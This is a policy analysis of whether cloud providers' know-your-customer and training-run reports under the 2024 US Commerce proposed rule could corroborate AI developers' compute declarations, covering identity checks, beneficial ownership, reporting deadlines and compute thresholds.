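# Cloud Providers' Know-Your-Customer Reports as a Check on AI Developers' Declarations

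## Two accounts of the same training run

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are, and who owns them, before and during service. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed extending them to cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers in large data centers. Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers of such models already make some declarations to public authorities. Outsiders can rarely test these declarations, so a cloud provider's report might serve as a check on them.

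### Chips, operations and rented machines

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. The 2024 proposed rule, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI law as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), defines a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This covers later adjustments to a finished model as well as the first long run. During a run, software feeds the model batches of data and changes the parameters slightly after each one. Each change requires a vast number of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of these operations is the run's compute. Regulators like this measure because it roughly tracks what a model will be able to do, and because a developer can estimate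 it before the run starts.

Accelerators, chips specialised for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, do nearly all of this arithmetic. A developer links thousands of them together for days or months. The compute they deliver follows from four quantities:

compute = number of accelerators × running time × peak rate of each × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the workload achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent utilisation, an accelerator with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 69 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would finish that run in about 96 days, and a run of 10^25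 FLOP in a little under ten days.

Some developers own their chips, but many rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The 2024 proposed rule adopts the definition of IaaS in *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), under which the provider offers processing, storage or networks, and the customer runs software of its own choosing on them, including the operating system. The definition includes "bare-metal" rental, in which one customer has a whole physical machine to itself, so it covers the way developers usually rent chips for large runs. Because the customer controls the software, the provider ordinarily knows which machines the customer had, for how long, and who paid, but not what the software did on them.

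The developer, by contrast, knows the model and the data. It can work out the compute from these, commonly by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text in the training data and then by six. The cloud provider and the developer can therefore each calculate a figure for the same run from different records.

A regulator has reasons to want both the developer's declaration and the cloud provider's report of the compute used in a training run. Legal duties begin at a compute threshold, so a developer whose run ends slightly above it gains by declaring a figure slightly below it. An honest developer can also get the figure wrong, for instance by leaving out an abandoned first attempt. The regulator can seldom check the figure from the finished model, because developers often keep the size of the model and of its training data secret. The provider keeps its own records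 so that it can bill correctly, and a developer can make a false declaration match them only with the provider's help or by deceiving it. Tax authorities similarly collect wage figures from employers as well as workers. Cloud providers are somewhat less independent than this comparison suggests, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all hold stakes in AI developers that are also their customers.

### What developers declare today

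The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a true declaration of compute. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition, which for most models means an estimate of compute. The developer must also keep technical documentation covering compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025.

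California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires a developer to state how much compute a training run used.

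Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's thresholds match California's, at 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a "large frontier developer". According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must register by the day the law takes effect, through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026. All frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

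Registration requires little information. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which predates the March signing, describes a disclosure statement that gives the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. Developers renew the statement every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York could infer from a company's registration that it has passed 10^26 operations with some model, but not which run that was, how far it exceeded the threshold or whose chips it used. The state could ask for more. MultiState points to a clause under which the Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which would seem to cover a compute figure for each run.

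Illinois has since joined the two states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their future depends partly on the federal government, because an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

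President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies developing the most capable models to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

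### How training runs entered a rule about hacking

The cloud side has a longer history and began as a response to cyberattacks from abroad. In 2015 President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over these attacks under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives a president wide control over foreign transactions while such an emergency lasts. Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, added cloud rental to the measures under that emergency. Foreign attackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could obtain records through the courts. Resellers, which rent capacity from a provider and rent it on to others, made the attackers even harder to trace.

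The order, which did not mention AI, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. It also listed the minimum records providers would have to keep: name, national identification number and address; means and source of payment; email and telephone details; and the IP addresses used to access the account, with dates and times. A separate part let the Secretary restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons or countries with a record of abuse.

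Commerce missed the deadline. On 24 September 2021 it published an advance notice, a request for comments that precedes any draft text, and received 21 replies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's eventual proposal, summarises them. Providers did not all collect the same data from new customers, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop capable attackers. Others warned that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers headquartered elsewhere.

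Executive Order 14110 then extended the project to AI training. Besides the duty it placed on developers, it required Commerce to make US providers report whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity, and to make providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, published one proposal to carry out both orders. Each provider would maintain a written customer identification program (CIP) for its foreign customers and report any qualifying training run to the department. The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment.

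In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the cloud report as a warning to "foreign malicious cyber actors". Commerce did not design it to check anyone's declaration. Under Order 14110, companies developing models in the United States would describe their own training runs, and cloud providers would describe the runs of foreigners. The proposed rule excluded accounts whose holder and beneficial owners were all US persons (a beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it). Most American developers would therefore have produced a declaration with no cloud report to compare it with. The clearest case of overlap is European. If a French company trained a large enough model on an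 American provider's machines, it would owe a declaration to Brussels, and its provider would owe a report to Washington. Using cloud reports to corroborate declarations would be a new purpose for them, and the rule's scope would have to be broader.

### What is left of the proposal

The proposal seems dormant. It has not become law, so no provider has a duty under it today to run a CIP or report a training run. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises a semiannual agenda of Commerce rules that is recent enough to include one from October 2025. The summary does not list the cloud proposal among the rules due within a year or among the long-term, completed or withdrawn ones. The nearest item is a long-term one on "certain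 transactions involving data centers". The summary covers rules that affect international trade and may omit others, so the proposal's absence does not establish whether Commerce has kept the proposal active or formally dropped it. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 sets out three main actions for the bureau, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.

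Order 13984, the older of the two orders behind the proposed rule, is still in force. It depends on a national emergency that lapses unless the president renews it each year. The Federal Register notice of 24 March 2026, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), records Trump's renewal for one year from 1 April 2026. It lists Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked. Commerce therefore still has an instruction, now more than five years old, to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Order 13984 also bars Commerce from using its power to restrict particular accounts until 180 days after final rules on identity verification.

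The training report has a weaker legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security based that part of its proposal on Order 14110 alone, and Trump removed the express instruction when he revoked the order. A government lawyer could still try to build the duty on what remains. The list of records in Order 13984 is a minimum, and section 7(a) lets the Secretary issue any rules and use any IEEPA powers necessary for the order's purposes. IEEPA itself allows the president to demand reports on the foreign transactions it covers. The lawyer could argue that if a model could automate cyberattacks, knowing who is training it serves the purposes of an order about cyberattacks.

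The argument is weak because Order 13984 is about people who misuse rented servers to attack others, and a foreign company that trains a large model on such servers isn't attacking anyone. The records the order lists also wouldn't reveal the size of a training run. Commerce could probably finish the identity checks under its existing authority, but a training report would be much safer legally if a new executive order or an act of Congress authorized it. A report on American customers would need separate legal authority anyway, since Order 13984 covers only foreign persons.

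Commerce has meanwhile used export controls to address foreign use of American chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the 2026 remote-access rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

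## How a cloud provider would verify who its customer is

A cloud report can corroborate a developer's declaration only if a regulator can tell that both concern the same company. The 2024 proposed rule would have left it to providers to identify their customers through their own customer identification programs. Providers could have tailored these programs to their size, products and risks, as long as the programs met minimum requirements.

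### Opening an account

The provider would first ask every applicant for enough information to decide whether it is a US person. The rule's text, as kept by AGORA, defines US persons as all US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any entity organized under US law. The rule, including its duty to report training runs, does not apply to accounts held and owned only by US persons. The provider cannot rely on an applicant's word alone for this and must use "reasonable due diligence" to establish who the applicant and its owners are.

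A foreign applicant would have to supply most of the details on Order 13984's list, such as its address, contact details and means of payment. It would also give any other names it trades under, the country under whose law it is organized, the names of its beneficial owners, and the places from which it will use the machines. Once the customer has started work, the provider would add the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out the national identification numbers on the order's list after commenters convinced it that checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary.

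Before opening an account, the provider must verify the identity of the foreign customer and of the beneficial owners. It may use documents, other methods such as a search of a company register, or both. The rule does not specify which documents are acceptable. The procedures must let the provider form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", a standard that US banks have worked under since 2003. A provider that followed sound procedures would therefore comply even if a good forgery deceived it.

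The program must specify what happens when verification fails, including when the provider will refuse an account, when it will close one, and on what terms a customer may use the machines in the meantime, for example with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The rule sets no deadline for this interim period, and Commerce asked the public whether to allow it at all. A cluster of 30,000 chips can pass 10^25 FLOP in under ten days, so a customer could finish a training run while the provider was still waiting for a certified passport.

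### A foreign developer with a Delaware subsidiary

Suppose a French AI company rents chips through a subsidiary registered in Delaware. The subsidiary signs the contract, so it is the customer, and it is a US person because it is organized under US law. If the rule applied only to the customer, any foreign developer could avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Delaware. The test therefore also covers the customer's beneficial owners, the individuals with substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent.

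The French parent owns all of the subsidiary, but a company cannot be a beneficial owner under this definition, so the provider has to look for the people behind the parent. If the founder lives in Paris and owns 40 percent of the parent, she is a foreign beneficial owner of the subsidiary and the account stays within the rule. If an American investor then buys 40 percent of the subsidiary directly, the parent's share falls to 60 percent and the founder's indirect share falls to 40 percent of that, or 24 percent. The definition contains no method for counting stakes held through other companies, so whether she still counts depends on whether the provider multiplies the two stakes or treats her as controlling the parent's whole 60 percent.

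Verification is harder still when the parent has many small shareholders, because none of them reaches 25 percent. The account's status then depends on who has "substantial control", a term that Commerce left undefined and asked the public to comment on. The chief executive in Paris probably has it. But the subsidiary's papers may name only a local director in San Francisco, who is a US person because he is there, whatever his nationality. If the provider accepts him as the only person in control, the rule doesn't cover the account and the provider files no report on the training run.

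To verify who its customer is, the provider needs the subsidiary's share register, the parent's shareholders, some evidence of who gives the subsidiary its instructions, and the residence or nationality of each of these people. A Delaware certificate proves only that the subsidiary exists. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a federal register of beneficial owners, but opened it to authorities and financial institutions, not to cloud providers. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, and PYMNTS's *FinCEN Deletes Ownership Data but Banks Keep the Risk* reports that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, has deleted ownership data. The provider would therefore depend mostly on what the customer chose to show it.

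Even a correct answer might not help a regulator much. The minimum record for this account would name the subsidiary and the founder, but not necessarily the French company that would make the declaration in Brussels. A rule meant to corroborate declarations should also require the name of the ultimate parent company. This would be a small change, since most providers could find the name in papers they had already collected.

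### Records, certificates and the exemption

The provider would keep its identity records for two years after the account closes or is last used. The records would include a copy or description of each document the provider relied on and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. Two years may be long enough for investigating a cyberattack, but a regulator could easily have questions later than that about how a model was trained. The provider would also have to require customers to report new beneficial owners, and to recheck customers periodically. AI start-ups often take on new investors, so an account that the rule didn't cover when it was opened could be covered later.

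Every year the provider would certify its program to Commerce on a form describing how it verifies identities and detects large training runs. The form would also give the number of customers and the number of foreign accounts still unverified, with a date for shutting down each of those accounts. Commerce could require the provider to hand over its written program within ten days, carry out its own assessments and request an audit. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the required detail goes beyond what US sanctions and export-control authorities expect of companies that check their customers. The form names no customers except foreign resellers, which would need programs of their own. Commerce would need a training report or a specific request to learn who the other customers are.

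A provider could escape most of this by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, which looks for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Gibson Dunn notes that such a program is necessary for an exemption but does not guarantee one. The Secretary of Commerce would also weigh how well the provider oversees resellers and cooperates with investigators. The Secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could revoke the exemption at any time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objected to this uncertainty in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* and asked for clear, broad exemptions for firms with good security. Some commenters on the 2021 notice had wanted no exemptions.

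The exemption is a serious weakness for checking declarations. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs, but it could choose its own checks for identifying the customer. The warning signs concern attacks, and a company that trains a model behind a nominee owner may show none of them. The largest providers would probably qualify most easily because they have the strongest security teams, and they also have the clusters on which large runs take place.

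Providers would also need to identify customers correctly to apply any restriction or ban the Secretary placed on particular foreign accounts. Such a measure would last up to 365 days unless renewed, and providers would have 180 days to apply it.

### How such checks perform in practice

Nobody has tested cloud providers' identity checks by posing as customers, but there is good evidence from firms that sell shell companies, which have no real business and can hide their owners. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, and most asked what identity documents the firm would need. International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, so in practice the seller must collect proof of identity.

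In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none at all. American firms did worse, with 41.5 percent of those that replied asking for no documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for a notarized document. Delaware was among the states where an untraceable company was easiest to get.

The researchers also randomly varied how suspicious the customer looked. In the international sample, a consultant from a low-risk country such as Sweden had to approach 11.5 firms on average before one offered a company without any identification. The figure was 11.3 for a consultant in government procurement from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and 18.5 for one whose profile suggested terrorist financing. About half of the international emails and 77 percent of the American ones got no answer.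 The silence was probably not a discreet way of turning away risky customers, because more than 90 percent of the silent firms also ignored a harmless inquiry.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported a second round of about 5,400 approaches, made in 2020 and 2021. Governments had tightened ownership rules since the first round, but the share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the decline in checking may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. The same paper describes ownership registers that require no proof, including Britain's, where an owner called Jesus Christ gave his country of residence as "Heaven".

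Banks are a closer comparison, since regulators supervise them and can fine them heavily. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. How often the banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner differed little, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2021) adds that about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers for any representative would have been enough. Banks tended to accept or reject the riskiest companies outright rather than look into them.

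In the first experiment, untraceable companies were about three times as hard to buy from firms in tax havens as from firms in rich countries, although many people assume tax havens are lax. The researchers found no violations in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas, and near-perfect records in several countries that regulate these firms. In the United States, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service in the email cut offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of approaches. Identity checks can therefore work when a regulator that firms take seriously enforces them, so Commerce's powers to assess and audit providers would matter more than the wording of the programs.

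### From shell companies to compute contracts

The high failure rates in the experiments probably overstate how often a provider would fail to know who was behind a very large contract. A shell company costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and a stranger can order one by email. The 69 million chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $138 million at an assumed $2 each, and no provider commits tens of thousands of chips on the basis of an email. The provider's sales staff negotiate for weeks, its finance department asks whether the customer can pay, and its engineers work with the customer's to keep the cluster running. Such customers are also few enough for the provider to investigate each one. The experiments recorded what firms said in early correspondence. In the shell-company study, the researchers never completed a purchase, and some firms might have asked for documents later.

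The banks' weakness in identifying owners does carry over to cloud providers. A credit check shows that a customer has money, so a well-funded subsidiary that pays in advance will pass whoever owns it. The provider also has no commercial reason to look for a foreign owner, since finding one brings paperwork and may lose it the contract. The banks that would have accepted papers for any representative could have collected documents diligently and still missed the owner. A cloud provider could easily make the same mistake with a Delaware subsidiary that has a local director.

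A developer that understates the compute used in a run it has admitted to has little reason to disguise its account, so ordinary checks should be enough to link the account to the company. But a developer that wants to conceal a whole run would rent through an affiliate that nobody connects with it, and the evidence that checks would uncover that link is much weaker.

### Cost, privacy and evasion

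The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposal would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 providers, and the high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the bureau said most of them probably don't resell cloud services. The bureau assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year and that checking each one would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. At the high end, keeping the written programs up to date costs slightly more than checking the customers. The bureau did not quantify the benefits.

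Twenty minutes might be enough to verify an individual with a passport, but it would not be enough to trace the owners of a French company through a Delaware subsidiary. The estimate of 1,000 new accounts a year also looks very low for the four providers that dominate the market. ITIF argued that staff would have to check documents remotely, in many languages, and that Americans would have to prove their identity too, since otherwise any foreigner could claim to be American. Commerce had already written in the proposal that it believed many providers collect this information, and had let them adapt their programs to their risks. If the aim is to check declarations, a fuller reply to ITIF would be to examine only customers who rent enough chips for a large training run. At the $157 an hour that Commerce assumed for a lawyer, spending 100 hours on the ownership of one such customer would cost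 $15,700, about 0.01 percent of the $138 million contract.

On privacy, ITIF warned that hackers would target stored scans of identity documents, that the European Union would resist, and that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars providers from handing customer records to the government. Commerce had addressed privacy only briefly in the proposal, where it replied to comments on its 2021 notice by saying that the data were either unprotected or covered by exemptions, without specifying which. A stronger defense of the proposal is that identity records would stay with the provider, and that the 1986 act already lets the government obtain them with a warrant or an administrative subpoena. That defense doesn't extend to a training report, which would routinely send a customer's details to Commerce, so Congress should expressly authorize such disclosure. Checking only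 large customers would also greatly reduce the number of passports on file.

ITIF's most fundamental objection was that the people the government most wants to find will cheat by using stolen identities, chains of shell companies or verified accounts bought on the black market. This is persuasive for hackers, who may need only a few servers for a few days. It is less persuasive for an AI developer who needs 30,000 accelerators for three months, because stolen card details would not cover the rental and a hobbyist's verified account would come with a hobbyist's limits. Chains of shell companies remain a real problem, since a rich developer can afford good lawyers and a plausible director.

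## When a training run must be reported, and what the report says

Providers would keep identity records themselves but report large training runs to Commerce separately. Under section 7.308 of the 2024 proposed rule, a provider would have to file a report whenever it has "knowledge" of a "covered transaction", even if it is exempt from the identity checks.

### Covered transactions

A covered transaction is one "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. AGORA's copy of the rule defines a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", so the duty to report can arise before training starts. The words "could result" widen the duty further. A foreign company that rents 30,000 accelerators for four months could train a very large model on them, whatever its stated purpose.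 On a literal reading, providers would have to report nearly every foreign rental of that size, without needing to find out what the customer's software was doing.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely between US persons. This objection is weaker for a provider's contract with the Delaware subsidiary of a French company. The contract looks like a dealing between US persons, but IEEPA extends to property in which a foreign national has any interest, and the French parent has an obvious one. The objection is stronger for wholly American customers, but the proposal excludes them.

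In the rule's simplest example of the duty to report, a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions for a report. The example assumes that the provider has seen the specifications, but a developer that rents bare machines doesn't need to disclose them, because the contract only has to specify the chips, dates and price.

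Another example concerns a US company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for using the US company's machines. The deal is a covered transaction if the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. Without this example, a provider might have argued that it had only bought shares and hadn't rented out any machines. Investors also usually see a company's business plan, so a provider that owns a stake in its customer may know far more about a planned training run than one that only rents machines to it.

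In the third example, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign one, and the specifications at first fall short of the technical conditions. After training starts, a change in the procedure or a new insight into the model's capabilities gives the US company reason to believe that the model will meet them, so the transaction becomes a covered one. The US company sees the change because it does the training itself. An ordinary provider would more likely notice a request for extra time. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer books 30,000 chips like the H100 for 60 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips can perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in that time. If the customer extends the booking to 100 days, the total passes 10^26, and the provider should report the extension.

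### Must a provider look?

Commerce took its definition of knowledge from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a provider has knowledge of a circumstance if it knows that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of "a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Commerce can infer that awareness when a provider consciously disregards facts it already has or willfully avoids learning them. A provider whose sales staff have read a customer's plans for a giant model can't avoid the reporting duty by keeping the plans from its compliance team. A provider that orders its staff never to ask what the chips are for probably can't avoid it either.

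The definition doesn't require a provider to inspect workloads or question customers whose accounts look ordinary. Many cloud customers pay for privacy, including from the provider, so a provider that has never asked about workloads could plausibly say it was following normal practice and not avoiding information. A developer that volunteers no information might then go unreported.

Other parts of the proposal push providers to look for large training runs. To complete the yearly certification form, for instance, a provider needs some way of detecting them. The bureau's commentary also treats it as a violation not to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" of, which sounds closer to a negligence standard than the definition does. Two law firms read the proposal as imposing a duty to look. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* says that providers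 would be responsible for determining whether a customer may be training such a model, and Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* says that they would need procedures for finding reportable transactions.

However, the form sets no minimum standard for detection, and a provider exempt from the identity rules doesn't file it. The largest cloud providers are the most likely to win an exemption, so they could have to report training runs to Commerce without being required to explain how they detect them.

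Commerce asked the public whether it should adopt red flags that would create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a large model. Adopting them would be the best fix. If the red flag were an order for more than a fixed number of chip-hours, the provider would find it in its own billing system, and would then have to report the customer or show that the presumption was wrong. Red flags would also partly answer the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's complaint that the rule gives providers no "workable standard" for recognising a covered transaction.

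### Deadlines

The provider must file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. It has another 15 days to answer any request from Commerce for more information, and 15 days to correct a report after discovering that it was inaccurate when filed. Foreign resellers report to the provider, which has 30 days from the transaction to forward their reports.

The Commerce Department would learn of a three-month training run near its start, but a ten-day run of 10^25 operations could finish before the department received a report, even one filed on time.

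The larger problem is that the provider would file most reports before it knew how much computing the customer had used. The rule requires an estimate of the operations and the "anticipated" start and completion dates, but it doesn't require another report when the run ends. The duty to correct errors probably doesn't help, because an honest forecast was accurate when filed even if the run later took twice as long. A separate clause treats statements to Commerce as continuing in effect until the provider tells Commerce otherwise, and a cautious lawyer might read that as a duty to update the forecast. Commerce could also ask for the final figures, but it would have to remember to ask. A rule meant to corroborate declarations should require a second report soon after the run, when the provider can replace its forecast with records of actual use.

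### What the report contains

The table lists everything the rule requires in a first report and who would normally have the information.

| Required information | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name and any trading names, address, and country of organization | Provider, from its identity checks |
| Beneficial owners, including the ultimate one | Customer; the provider can verify some of this |
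| Email address and telephone number | Provider |
| Means and source of payment, such as card, account, transaction or virtual-wallet numbers | Provider |
| IP addresses used to access or manage the account, with dates and times | Provider |
| Places from which the training request originates | Customer; the provider can infer some from IP addresses |
| Estimated number of operations in the run | Customer; the provider can make a rougher estimate |
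| Anticipated start and completion dates | Customer; the provider knows the rental dates |
| Training practices, including the model of the main accelerator | Provider for the accelerator, customer for the rest |
| Policies for storing and protecting the trained model's parameters (its weights) | Customer |
| Security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code or did other major damage | Customer; the provider knows of incidents on its own systems |

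Of the information the report requires, the provider itself knows mainly the customer's identity. It would have to ask for the rest, which mostly concerns the training run. The report has no field for the number of accelerators, the chip-hours, the data center or the name of the model. The provider knows the first three better than anyone, and Commerce would need the chip-hours and the type of chip to check the estimated number of operations.

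The rule doesn't require the provider to explain how it reached that estimate either. A provider could ask the customer by email and copy the answer into the form. The report would then match the developer's declaration without corroborating it, because both figures would come from the developer. Commerce could easily avoid this by requiring providers to report the number of chips, the hours and the source of the estimate.

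The report is slightly more likely than the identity records to name the parent company. It must name the foreign customer or the customer's foreign beneficial owner. The instructions allow that owner to be a company, although the rule defines beneficial owners as individuals. A provider whose customer is the Delaware subsidiary of a French company could therefore name the French parent, but the text doesn't clearly require it to.

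Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That seems long enough to copy names and payment details from an account, but much too short to collect a customer's security record over four years. The provider must also certify that the whole report is "true, correct, and complete". The maximum civil penalty for a violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the $138 million contract for a 10^26 run, the maximum would be $276 million. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

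### Who should answer for the figures

BSA (2024), a software-industry association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, accepted that know-your-customer rules could help the government see who is developing the most capable models. It objected that providers often lack the information this report requires, and the table largely supports this objection. BSA wanted Commerce to place the duty on customers instead. It also asked for an international framework for reporting advanced models and for the removal of criminal penalties.

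Moving the reporting duty to customers would solve the provider's problem, but Commerce would then receive a second declaration from the developer instead of an independent account of the run to check the first against. It makes more sense to divide the form, so that the customer signs the part on its training practices and security, and the provider signs the part on the machines, dates and payments.

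The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a milder proposal, that providers be allowed to rely on customers' certificates about their models. Such certificates have some value, because the proposed rule forbids false statements to Commerce made "indirectly through any other person", so a developer that lied to its provider in order to mislead the government would itself risk prosecution. But if a certificate were always enough, a dishonest developer could avoid being reported by signing a false one. A provider that accepts a certificate should have to compare it with the size of the order. If a customer certifies that it is training only small models and then books 30,000 accelerators for three months, the provider shouldn't be able to claim ignorance.

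BSA also argued that the reports would make providers violate the Stored Communications Act, which is part of the 1986 privacy act. The Software & Information Industry Association made the same objection and said Commerce would have to fix the conflict or explain it away (SIIA 2024). Without express authority from Congress, providers might be able to rely on consent, because the act lets them disclose a customer's records with the customer's lawful consent. Providers negotiate contracts with large customers and could add a clause to each contract in which the customer consents to training reports. A court might doubt that consent is voluntary if the government forces every provider to demand it, so this route is less certain than legislation.

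### The missing threshold

The proposal describes the models it covers in words and sets no numerical threshold. A model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that could aid or automate activities such as finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets or spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or could easily be modified to do so. A provider could hardly apply the rule without a numerical threshold, because a provider that rents out bare machines can't count a model's parameters, and nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

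Commerce intended to set the technical conditions later, in "interpretive rules" published in the Federal Register. Any model that met them would be covered, regardless of what it could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security said only that the conditions might include the compute used to pre-train a model, its first long training run on general data. BSA said the phrase "technical parameters of concern" was too imprecise for providers to work with.

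In the meantime, section 4.2(c) of Order 14110 set two conditions, and a run had to meet both. It had to use more than 10^26 operations. It also had to take place on a cluster in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

The second part of the interim test would have excluded many large runs. A peak of 10^20 operations per second requires about 100,000 H100s, or about half as many if one counts the chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 30,000 would fall short on either count, so a developer could have used it to perform 10^26 operations without triggering a report. The run would have taken 96 days, compared with 29 days on 100,000 chips. A developer could also have avoided the report by splitting the run between two data centers. Trump's revocation of the order ended the interim test as well,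 so a final rule would now need its own threshold.

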